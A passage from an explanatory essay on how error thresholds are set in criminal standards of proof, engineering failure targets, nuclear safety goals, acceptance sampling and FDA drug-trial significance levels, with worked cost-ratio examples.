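Newer sources mostly add counts. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reports 3,797 American exonerations since 1989, of which 37% were for murder. Murder accounts for a far smaller share of convictions, so the figure probably reflects how closely people review murder cases as well as how often courts get them wrong. Researchers have also surveyed prisoners and retested stored DNA to estimate wrongful conviction rates for other crimes, but prisoners may lie, and DNA testing helps only in cases where the culprit left DNA.

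Wrongful acquittals are even harder to count because guilty people who have been acquitted, unlike innocent prisoners, have every reason to keep their cases closed. *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior* (Laudan, 2013) explains that an acquittal means only that the prosecution failed to prove guilt, so the verdict doesn't show whether the defendant was innocent.

Laudan (2018) infers that wrongful acquittals are much more common than wrongful convictions, because juries generally acquit defendants who are 70% to 90% likely to be guilty. If 100 acquitted defendants each had an 80% probability of guilt, about 80 of the acquittals would be wrong. The logic is sound, but the number of wrongful acquittals depends on how many defendants fall in that range. Laudan relies partly on a study by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel that compared juries' verdicts with the views of the judges who heard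 the same cases. Those views are useful evidence about guilt, but judges can be wrong.

### When people respond to the standard

So far we have assumed that the same people come to court whatever the standard. Kaplow objects that the standard also affects what people do beforehand. A stricter standard makes punishment for harmful acts less likely, so more people commit them. It also makes mistaken punishment for harmless acts that look harmful less likely, so more people do those too, and some of these people end up in court.

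For example, a shop's lawful promotion can resemble predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive out a rival. Suppose 1,000 firms could run a lawful promotion, worth $10,000 to 100 of them and $3,000 to the other 900. Another 200 firms could engage in predatory pricing, worth $20,000 to 100 of them and $14,000 to the other 100. The authorities take one in ten of these campaigns to court, lawful or not, and the fine is $200,000.

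Under the looser of two standards, the court fines 20% of the innocent firms that come before it and 80% of the guilty ones. A lawful promotion carries an expected fine of 10% × 20% × $200,000, or $4,000, so the 900 firms with $3,000 to gain do not run promotions. Predatory pricing carries an expected fine of $16,000, which deters the firms with $14,000 to gain. Under the stricter standard, the court fines 10% of the innocent firms and 60% of the guilty ones. The expected fines fall to $2,000 for a promotion and $12,000 for predatory pricing. Both are less than the firms stand to gain, so every firm goes ahead.

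| | Looser standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful promotions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Predatory campaigns | 100 | 200 |
| Innocent firms in court | 10 | 100 |
| Guilty firms in court | 10 | 20 |
| Innocent firms fined | 2 | 10 |
| Guilty firms cleared | 2 | 8 |
| Share of fines that are mistaken | 20% | 45% |

The stricter standard halves an innocent firm's chance of losing in court, yet five times as many innocent firms pay fines, because ten times as many are in court. It may still be the better standard, because the 900 extra promotions are worth $2.7 million to the firms that run them, while fines only transfer money to the state. If we ignore the predators' profits and the cost of the trials, it is better as long as each of the 100 extra predatory campaigns does less than $27,000 of harm.

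In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (2012), Kaplow shows that if the authorities scrutinise harmful and harmless acts at the same rate, a stricter standard increases the number of mistaken penalties when a 1% fall in the expected penalty increases the number of harmless acts by more than 1%. How often that happens is an empirical question. It is plausible for pricing, share offerings and risky medical treatment, which people can easily avoid. It is much less plausible for burglary, since few people give up harmless activities for fear of being wrongly convicted of it.

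A stricter standard of proof could also increase the number of wrongful convictions for ordinary crime. Epps points out in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* that if a strict standard leads to more crime, the police will make more arrests and courts will have more opportunities to convict the wrong person. The total rises only if the increase in innocent defendants more than offsets each one's lower risk of conviction. If the stricter standard halved that risk, the number of innocent defendants would have to more than double, which would probably take an enormous rise in crime.

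Kaplow's argument also creates a problem for laws that define the standard as a probability. The probability that a defendant is guilty depends partly on who comes to court, which depends on how much evidence people expect the court to require. Several levels of evidence may therefore satisfy "more likely than not", or none may. Kaplow thinks lawmakers should instead choose the required strength of evidence based on its effects on harmful and harmless conduct.

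### The cost of punishment

Most defences of the criminal standard rely on the moral judgement that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, Rizzolli and Saraceno (2011) try to justify favouring the accused without that judgement.

They begin with a result that the economist Ivan Png published in 1986. Acquitting guilty people makes crime more attractive, but convicting innocent people also does so, because it makes honesty less rewarding. Suppose the police charge honest and dishonest people at the same rate *q*, and punishment costs a convicted person *c*. A person who cares only about his own expected gain offends if

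gain from the crime > *q* × *c* × (chance of conviction if guilty − chance of conviction if innocent).

Both errors shrink the bracketed term by the same amount, so they weaken deterrence equally. If deterrence were all that mattered, the best standard would minimise the sum of the two error rates. For bell curves two standard deviations apart, that standard is a cutoff of 1, where the curves cross.

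But the state pays for prisons, and prisoners suffer in them whether or not they are guilty. Near the cutoff of 1, a stricter standard greatly reduces punishment while weakening deterrence very little.

| Cutoff | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Difference, which deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 68.3 points |
| 1.2 | 78.8% | 11.5% | 67.3 points |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 62.5 points |
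| 2.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 47.7 points |

Moving the cutoff from 1.0 to 1.2 reduces the conviction rate by about five percentage points among the guilty and four among the innocent, so the gap between the two rates, which is what deters crime, shrinks by only one point. Further increases reduce deterrence by larger and larger amounts. The best cutoff is therefore above 1, and it is higher when punishment is costly relative to the harm done by the crime. Rizzolli and Saraceno suggest that this is why authorities can impose cheap administrative penalties on weaker evidence than a prison sentence requires.

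The argument justifies some bias in favour of the accused, but perhaps not as much as the law contains. If jurors start from even odds, a cutoff of 1.2 means convicting at a 60% probability of guilt, and even a cutoff of 2.0 means only 88%. Reaching 91% would require punishment to be very costly compared with the crime, or some extra moral weight on wrongful convictions, which Rizzolli and Saraceno accept. Their model also leaves out the crimes that prison prevents by confining offenders.

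Kaplow doubts that costly punishment clearly favours a stricter standard, since a stricter standard also increases the number of people who commit harmful or suspicious acts and may then be punished. His position is compatible with Rizzolli and Saraceno's because they start from the standard that deters the most crime, where a slight change has almost no effect on the number of offenders. Kaplow's model includes harmless acts that people give up for fear of punishment, so the best standard in his model is generally a different one, and moving away from it can bring many more people to court.

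### What to monitor

A court's error record can be misleading even if it is complete. Kaplow imagines a city where the police ticket parked cars at random and judges decide each case by tossing a coin. Paying the meter gives no protection, so nobody pays. The court therefore never punishes an innocent driver, even though the system is useless. In contrast, a system that deterred nearly all harmful acts might punish only a few people, most of them innocent.

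A justice ministry should therefore track what happens outside court as well as inside, including how many people become victims of crime, how many lawful activities people abandon for fear of punishment, how many cases the authorities bring, and how strong those cases are. Kaplow notes that police could reduce the share of mistaken verdicts by arresting many unlikely suspects whom courts would almost always clear.

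Laudan (2008), in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, proposes comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with their risk of becoming the victim of someone a court falsely acquitted. This comparison is better than a ratio of verdicts because it concerns harm to people. It still omits crimes by offenders who were never tried but whom a looser standard would have deterred.

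To measure the courts' accuracy, the ministry would need to reinvestigate a random sample of convictions and acquittals with equal effort. Exoneration counts are a poor substitute because they depend on who looks for wrongful convictions. In *European exonerations*, a dedicated review body had helped to correct only 12 of 144 wrongful convictions. If a country created such a body, exonerations could rise without its trials becoming less accurate.

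Regulators have a similar gap in their records, but for the opposite kind of error. They can track approved products and find out which ones cause harm, but they have no record of the good that a safe product would have done if they hadn't blocked it. To estimate how often they block safe products, they need to test some rejected products further or allow limited use under supervision.

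## Acceptable failure rates in engineering

Engineers can make a bridge less likely to collapse by spending more on it, whereas a court has no influence over whether a defendant is guilty. Engineers therefore have to decide how much risk to leave in the design, as well as whether the finished bridge is fit to open. Extra steel never reduces the probability of collapse to zero, and the money spent on it could instead prevent deaths elsewhere.

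### The cost-optimal failure probability

Suppose that each tenfold cut in the probability of failure costs c, and that a failure costs F. Starting from certain failure, it takes log₁₀(1/p) tenfold cuts to reach a probability of p, so

total expected cost = c × log₁₀(1/p) + p × F.

Lowering p raises the first term and reduces the second, and the total is lowest where a tiny change in p affects both equally. The first term has a slope of −c / (2.3p), since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, and the second has a slope of F. The two cancel when

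p = c / (2.3 × F).

If c is $1 million and F is $1 billion, the best probability is about 4 in 10,000.

| Probability of failure | Spending on safety | Expected loss from failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2.0 million | $10.0 million | $12.0 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 4.3 in 10,000 | $3.4 million | $0.4 million | $3.8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $4.0 million | $0.1 million | $4.1 million |
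| 1 in 1,000,000 | $6.0 million | $0.001 million | $6.0 million |

As with the decision threshold, the best probability depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the loss alone is a hundred times larger, the best probability is a hundred times lower, about 4 in a million. Reaching it takes two more tenfold cuts, which together cost $2 million.

An engineer who is unsure of F should err towards a lower failure probability, because in this example a probability ten times too high costs an extra $2.9 million, while one ten times too low wastes about $0.6 million.

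The formula assumes that every tenfold cut in the probability of failure costs the same. Later cuts often cost more, because engineers make the cheap improvements first and the remaining failures tend to have causes that nobody foresaw. In that case, the best probability of failure is higher than the formula gives.

### Buildings and bridges

Structural engineers come closest to using this calculation. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) publishes a model code for designers. Its *Target Reliability* gives the following maximum probabilities of failure per year, derived from cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures.

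| Relative cost of added safety | Minor consequences (silos, masts) | Moderate consequences (offices, apartments) | Large consequences (main bridges, hospitals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Normal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Small | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The international standard ISO 2394 has the same values, according to course slides from JCSS (2025). The middle value, 1 in 100,000 a year, applies to the most common case. The formula gives about that figure if a failure costs a thousand times as much as a tenfold cut in its probability and the building stands for 50 years, because the probability in the formula then covers all 50 years. The formula also explains why JCSS allows weaker targets for structures with short working lives.

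The direct cost of a failure is less than the construction cost in the "minor" class and four to nine times the construction cost in the "large" class. The target is ten to twenty times stricter in the "large" column than in the "minor" column, roughly as the formula predicts. It is a hundred times stricter in the bottom row than in the top row, so the price of safety affects these targets more than the damage a collapse would do.

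The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) usually accepts a higher probability of failure in an existing building than in a new one, although the lives of the people inside are worth just as much. It does so because strengthening a finished building costs far more than adding steel to a new design, and the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

JCSS admits that assigning structures to these classes is difficult. An engineer who classes the cost of making a hospital safer as "normal" rather than "small" accepts five times the probability of collapse. Many designers never see the probabilities. Vrouwenvelder explains in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* that code writers convert them into partial factors, the safety margins that designers apply to loads and strengths. The targets leave out human error, so real buildings may fail at higher rates than those in the table.

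### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures by severity and sets a maximum probability for each class. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on certifying the systems of large aircraft, gives these approximate limits.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
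| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter. Assuming a tenfold cut in the failure rate costs the same in every class, these limits are right only if each class is a hundred times as bad as the one before. But the figure of one in a billion came from accident rates, not from weighing costs. When British officials certified the Concorde in the 1960s, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that accidents caused by systems should happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. To simplify the analysis,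 they then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each less than once in a billion flight hours.

Fleets fly so many hours that even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight hour matters. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulate 75 million hours. Over that time, each type of catastrophic failure at the limit has about a 7.5% chance of occurring somewhere in the fleet. If a crash costs $1 billion, making one type of failure ten times rarer would save about $68 million on average, and would be worth doing if it cost less than that. A hundred types of failure, all at the limit, would cause seven or eight crashes on average. The FAA does not treat its figures as goals for the accident rate, and considers the safety record of aircraft certified this way acceptable.

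The FAA also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so designers need backups. Suppose two systems each fail once in 30,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. If one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both systems, such as a blocked pipe shared by two pressure sensors, both will fail together about thirty times as often. The FAA therefore does not accept a calculated probability as sufficient proof, especially where experience shows that the failure can happen.

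Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want authorities to set an acceptable failure probability for AI systems on the aviation model.

### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers and their customers use error thresholds to decide whether to accept goods. Testing every item may be too expensive or destroy the items, so a buyer tests a sample and rejects the whole batch if the sample contains too many defects. Rejecting a good batch is a false positive, and its probability is called the producer's risk. Accepting a bad batch is a false negative, and its probability is called the buyer's risk.

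Suppose a good batch has 1% defective items and a bad one has 8%.

| Sampling plan | Good batches rejected | Bad batches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Test 50, accept if none is defective | 39% | 1.5% |
| Test 50, accept if at most 1 is defective | 9% | 8% |
| Test 100, accept if at most 3 are defective | 2% | 4% |

With 50 items, the buyer can only lower one risk by raising the other. Testing 100 items lowers both risks compared with the second plan. The producer and buyer can agree on the plan in a contract and set a price that reflects who bears which risk.

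Buyers also approve whole production processes. A common measure is the capability index, the distance from the average measurement to the nearest specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. A factory might approve any process with an estimated index of at least 1.33, which puts the average four standard deviations from the limit. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, point out that these estimates often come from only 20 to 50 measurements. A process whose true index is exactly 1.33 will pass about half the time, and with so few measurements, one slightly below 1.33 will pass almost as often.

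They propose the familiar threshold formula, under which the buyer should approve a process only when the probability that it is below standard is at most 1 / (1 + L). This adds a safety margin to the required estimate. With L at 19, the tolerated probability is 5%, so a process needs an estimated index of about 1.69 from 32 measurements, or about 1.46 from 200. A supplier can therefore lower the required estimate by providing more data.

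Jiang and Yang applied the new rule to 880 dimensions of a manufactured product, each measured 32 times. Under the simple 1.33 rule, 396 dimensions passed. Under the new rule, 355 passed with L at 10, and 320 passed with L at 50. Every dimension that passed the new rule had also passed the simple one, and nearly all the newly rejected dimensions were close to the threshold. With L at 50, their estimate of the expected loss fell by 86%.

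That estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knew which dimensions were truly below standard, so Jiang and Yang calculated the loss from the same estimated probabilities that their rule uses, which made the rule almost certain to do well. They also report a 99% reduction in a simulation with an L of 100, but the simulated process was exactly at 1.33, which they define as good enough, and they counted every approval of it as an error. The rule also ignores the base rate, although a supplier with a long record of good processes should need a smaller margin than an unknown one.

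### Nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the risk from reactors with the other risks people face. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the first full set of numerical safety goals in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The proposal, described in NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, included a goal of less than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and limits on the risk to the most exposed individuals and to society.

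Under the policy the NRC later adopted, an average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. Similarly, the risk of fatal cancer from reactor operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, the first goal is a risk of no more than 5 in 10 million per year. The NRC stresses that these are goals, not limits.

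Deaths near a nuclear plant are hard to predict, so designers usually work with limits on core damage and radioactive release instead. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, damage to a reactor's core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000. A hundred reactors that barely met these limits would average one damaged core a century and one large early release a millennium.

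The 1980 committee added a cost test for risks that already met its other criteria, because comparing risks does not show whether a further improvement is worth its cost. It suggested that operators spend up to $1 million to avert each delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert each early death. The goals the NRC adopted are not regulations, but they shaped the cost-benefit guidelines it uses to decide whether to require changes at existing plants.

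### Is the US regulator too averse to risk?

The 1980 committee also estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours, roughly a year's output from a large reactor. Its goal for a nuclear plant was fewer than two cancer deaths for the same output. On those figures, if a regulator blocks a reactor that meets the goal and a coal plant keeps running instead, the decision causes at least eight extra deaths a year. The number would be much smaller if wind or solar power, rather than coal, took the reactor's place.

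President Donald Trump made this kind of false positive central to Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, May 2025). In it, he accuses the NRC of guarding against remote risks without proper regard for the costs of "such risk aversion", and notes that only two of the reactors the agency has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. That count does not show how many safe reactors the NRC blocked, since high construction costs may have discouraged companies from applying or building.

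The order tells the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. A deadline saves money if applications would otherwise sit idle. But if the deadline leaves reviewers with less evidence, they will make more errors of at least one kind, whatever cost ratio they use. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC has lost many staff and that Commissioner Bradley Crowell said the most experienced people were leaving.

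Trump also told the NRC to reconsider two principles of radiation protection. The linear no-threshold model assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. The ALARA principle requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and require stronger precautions as workers' doses approach the limit. But it kept the linear model because it found too little evidence for a safe threshold, as Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains.

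The proposal drew criticism from both directions. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said it would expose people to more radiation to save the industry money, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) says the NRC changed almost nothing. It cites researchers at Idaho National Laboratory who found that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm below 10,000 millirems at low dose rates. The same result would be expected if the harm were real but too small for the studies to detect.

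If the linear model is right, Lyman has the better argument in principle. A given amount of added radiation then does as much harm just below the limit as just above it, so operators should avoid it whenever they can cheaply, as ALARA requires. Critics of ALARA reply that inspectors have treated "reasonably achievable" as "possible", which would make operators spend far more than the reduction in cancer is worth. But the NRC could solve that problem by stating how much operators should spend to avoid a given dose, as its advisers suggested in 1980.

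The NRC expects the change to save the nuclear industry $9.53 million a year, according to Reason. If averting a death is worth $10 million, one extra fatal cancer a year would cancel the saving. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the change to also help designers of new reactors by making the requirements clearer. He says the exposure standards are not changing. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC expected to complete the rule within months.

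Other parts of the programme are further along. On 3 November 2026, the NRC published a final rule to speed up licensing hearings, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Two weeks later it issued a rule that limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which drafted the original safety goals, mainly to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that this rule will take effect in February 2027 unless it attracts significant objections.

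### Objections to pricing risk

Many people object to putting a price on human life, and JCSS concedes that its method becomes controversial when deaths make up much of the expected loss. It suggests calculating the cost per life saved instead and comparing it with the cost in similar systems. Suppose $2 million would reduce a bridge's yearly probability of collapse from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million for 50 years, and a collapse would kill 100 people. The money would save 0.045 lives on average, or one life per $44 million. If crash barriers save one life per $2 million, spending the same money on them would save about one life.

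An engineer who refuses to put a monetary value on lives still implies one when she decides that a structure has enough steel. An unstated value is likely to vary between projects, and then the same total spending saves fewer people. This is a good answer to the objection that pricing lives is heartless, but it does not settle what the value should be or whether a company should choose it.

A company may have a strong incentive to accept too high a probability of failure. If a factory owner would pay for only a tenth of the damage from an explosion, the failure probability that is cheapest for the owner is ten times the one that is best for everyone. Liability law and insurance can reduce this gap, but not where the damage would exceed everything the company owns. Regulators therefore have good reason to set the target probability themselves and to include everyone's losses in F.

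Even then, adding up losses ignores who suffers them. A yearly risk of 1 in 100 to ten people and a risk of 1 in a million to 100,000 people both cause one death per decade on average. Most people would think the first much worse, particularly if the ten get little benefit from the project and never agreed to it. *Determination of target safety for structures* (Holicky, Diamantidis and Sykora) finds that economic arguments seem to influence structural design more than criteria for human safety do. The 1980 nuclear proposal first limited the risk to the most exposed people, and only then weighed further reductions against their cost. Such a limit treats people more fairly but can mean spending more per life saved.

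The public also dreads one large accident more than many small ones that together kill the same number of people. The nuclear committee allowed for this with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. Such a coefficient is usually applied as an exponent to the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths. A planner who followed this rule would prefer a hazard that kills one person three times a year to one that kills 1,000 people once in a thousand years, although the first kills three times as many people on average.

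That is hard to defend if only deaths matter. But a large accident can also overwhelm hospitals, destroy a town or make farmland unusable, and F should include these losses. Estimating them directly is better than multiplying the death toll by a factor nobody can check, because it shows planners which losses justify the extra spending and which might be cheaper to prevent another way.

The targets for buildings assume that the owner will repair or rebuild after a failure. JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis for a structure whose failure would cost more than about nine times as much as its construction and a very large sum in absolute terms. The analysis may show that the structure should not be built. Suppose no affordable design can reduce the probability of failure below 1 in 100,000. If a failure would cost $1 trillion, the remaining risk has an expected cost of $10 million, so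 the project should not go ahead unless its benefits exceed its other costs by at least that much.

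## Setting the error rate for drug approval

People who write building codes can derive a target failure rate from costs, but drug regulators mostly rely on a convention. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The main evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients receive the drug and which receive a placebo or the existing treatment. A Type I error means approving a useless and perhaps harmful drug, and a Type II error means rejecting a good one.

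The customary significance level is 2.5% in a one-sided test, which counts only results in the drug's favour. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing. Companies usually recruit enough patients to give a good drug an 80% or 90% chance of passing. According to *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), these values came into medicine from other industries, mainly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences.

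### The two-trial rule

The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, a standard that BioPharma Dive dates to the 1960s. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial, so if the trials are independent, its chance of passing both is 1 in 1,600. But a good drug with a 90% chance of passing each trial has only an 81% chance of passing both, so requiring a second trial raises the share of such drugs rejected from 10% to 19%.

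How much the second trial helps depends on how many of the tested drugs work.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those passing one trial | Useless drugs among those passing two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |

In theory, a single trial with as many patients as the two combined would be even better, because at a significance level of 1 in 1,600 it would reject only about 9% of good drugs. The main advantage of a separate second trial is that different doctors in different hospitals may avoid a mistake that spoiled the first. If both trials share a flaw, such as a poor comparison treatment, their errors are correlated, like those of two sensors on the same pipe.

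### Putting a price on each error

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) looks for the significance level that minimizes expected harm to patients. The 2015 working paper describes the method, which counts harm to health but not financial costs.

Suppose a trial gives the drug to n patients and the comparison treatment to another n. Let N be the number of people with the disease, h the harm that a useless drug's side effects do to each of them, and s the severity of the disease, which is what each of them loses if the FDA rejects a good drug. The total harm is

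N × h × (chance of approval) + n × h, if the drug is useless,

N × s × (chance of rejection) + 0.00004 × n × N × s, if the drug works.

The first term in each line is the expected harm from a wrong decision, and the second is the harm from running the trial. If the drug is useless, n patients take it during the trial without benefit. If it works, each extra patient delays approval for everyone, and the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm does 4% as much harm as never approving the drug.

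Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated severity from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States:

s = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

Years with a disability are weighted by how bad it is, with a weight of 0.005 for mild anaemia and 0.519 for the terminal phase of cancer without medication. The formula gives a severity, s, of 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. It gives 0.07 for the adverse effects of medical treatment in general, and the paper uses this value as h for every drug. The cost ratio L, the cost of a wrong approval divided by the cost of a wrong rejection, is h/s.

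The researchers assumed that half of the drugs work. For a trial of a given size, the best cutoff then depends on L, as it did for the braking systems. A larger trial reduces both errors but causes more harm while it runs. They therefore chose the size and the cutoff together to minimise the total harm from the errors and the trial itself.

| Disease | L | Patients per arm | Best significance level | Good drugs rejected |
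|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.10 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.14 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.26 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.4 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

These figures are from the 2015 version. In the final version, Isakov and colleagues put the best significance level at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

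The level for prostate cancer is strict more because the trial is large than because of L. With that many patients, the best level would be about 1.5% even if the two errors were equally costly. For pancreatic cancer, equal costs would give a level of about 8% at the trial size in the table, and the low L raises it further.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease would make a conventional trial, with a 2.5% significance level and 90% power, the best design. It would have a severity of about 0.02 and only 17,500 patients. Those values imply an L of about 3, so a regulator who used this design for pancreatic cancer would be acting as if a wrong approval were three times as bad as a wrong rejection. Based on the burden-of-disease figures, it is a tenth as bad.

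### How much depends on the assumptions

That comparison assumes that half of all tested drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo defend this assumption by appealing to equipoise, the principle that doctors should randomise patients only when they are unsure which treatment is better. But a patient can reasonably be unsure whether to take a drug that will probably fail. With an L of 0.1, an untested drug is worth taking if its chance of working is above about 9%.

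If only one drug in ten works, the same formulas give a best significance level of about 4% for pancreatic cancer, with about 1,700 patients in each arm. This is much closer to the conventional 2.5% than the 27.9% given by the 50% assumption. That assumption also implies that a conventional trial is worse than no trial, which few doctors would accept. Approving a pancreatic cancer drug without a trial would have an expected cost of 0.035 per patient, compared with 0.030 for the best trial and 0.058 for a conventional trial with 90% power.

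Another problem is that the model sets the harm of wrongly rejecting a drug equal to the severity of the disease. This treats every effective drug as a cure, although the trials in the model are designed to detect a small effect, an eighth of a standard deviation. A drug that relieved only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer would have an L of about 1.

A follow-up on ten cancer trials used more realistic inputs. Its main calculations assumed a 35% chance that a cancer drug works, based on past trials. They also assumed that an effective drug would typically extend a late-stage patient's life by 30%, and that a toxic one would shorten it by two months on average. The researchers then compared the best designs with those of trials under way at the Alliance for Clinical Trials in Oncology, a group with funding from the US National Cancer Institute.

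| Disease | Actual patients and level | Best patients and level |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 400, 5% | 104, 47.5% |
| Metastatic prostate cancer | 1,224, 2.5% | 676, 20.4% |
| Stage III colon cancer | 2,500, 2.5% | 2,232, 2.3% |
| Early prostate cancer | 464, 2.5% | 418, 0.9% |

Seven of the ten trials had a best level above 10%, and the other three were below 2.5%. The two prostate cancer trials differed so much that a single level would suit neither. The results were sensitive to the prior chance of success. When the researchers raised the assumed chance that a brain cancer drug was ineffective from 65% to 80%, its best level fell from 48% to 19%, still far above 2.5%.

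The original model also treats the FDA's decision as final. In practice, doctors may discover that an approved drug is harmful, and a company may test a rejected one again. The follow-up allows for this crudely by assuming that a toxic drug stays on the market for ten years and that a replacement for a wrongly rejected drug takes ten years to arrive. Faster detection of bad drugs would reduce L and justify a looser level. But approval can slow learning, because patients who can get a drug have little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo.

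Companies would respond to a looser level too. At 47.5%, a company with a useless brain cancer drug would have almost an even chance of approval after testing it on about a hundred people. More companies would test drugs that were unlikely to work, so the share of tested drugs that work would fall, making the 47.5% level too loose. The researchers recognised that such levels could encourage marginal drugs and suggested fixed-term approvals that would expire unless further data confirmed the benefit.

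### Visible and invisible victims

Doctors and journalists can often find people injured by a harmful drug, but seldom the patients who died because the FDA rejected a good one, since their death certificates name only the disease. An official who fears blame therefore has a reason to be stricter than the harms justify. Suppose a wrong approval does a tenth as much harm as a wrong rejection (L = 0.1), so the FDA should approve any drug with more than a 9% chance of working. An official who counts only a tenth of the harm from wrong rejections will act as if L were 1 and require a chance above 50%.

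The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious. It cites a working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo, but they studied significance levels, not officials' motives. They also found the 2.5% level too lax for diabetes and prostate cancer, which fear of blame would not explain. Using one level for every disease explains why it is too strict for some and too lax for others. Officials probably do have an incentive to avoid blame, but how far it distorts their decisions is unclear.

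A defender of strict approval can reply that doctors treat approval as a sign that a drug works. In a conventional trial with 90% power, a good drug is 36 times as likely to pass as a useless one. In the 27.9% design, it is about 3.5 times as likely. If one tested drug in ten worked, more than two thirds of the drugs that passed the looser test would be useless. Doctors who noticed this might distrust good drugs as well, and companies that already had approval would have less reason to pay for better evidence. This reply is strongest where doctors see only that a drug was approved. A label stating how likely the drug is to work would preserve some of their trust, but it would not produce the missing evidence.

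### Bayesian trials

In January 2026 the FDA took a step towards using prior probabilities openly by publishing draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It covers trials that combine new data with a prior, a statement of how large the drug's effect is likely to be. An informative prior draws on outside evidence such as earlier trials. The FDA thinks these methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to recruit.

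Suppose a trial in children finds an effect 1.5 standard errors above zero, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. A one-sided 2.5% test requires 1.96, so the drug fails. If trials in adults suggest that the effect in children is about 2 standard errors, give or take 1, combining the two sources gives a 99.3% probability that the drug helps children, compared with about 93% from the children's trial alone. If the FDA approved any drug with a probability above 97.5%, it would pass. However, with the same adult results, a drug that did nothing for children would pass 22% of the time.

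Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek write in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* that the FDA no longer insists on controlling the Type I error rate when the prior is informative, though it still does when the prior is noninformative. They call this a major break from the past but see the logic in it, because the Type I error rate is calculated on the assumption that the drug has no effect, which earlier evidence may already make unlikely. In the example, the 22% matters little if the adult results carry over to children, but a great deal if the company has chosen only the adult trials that went well.

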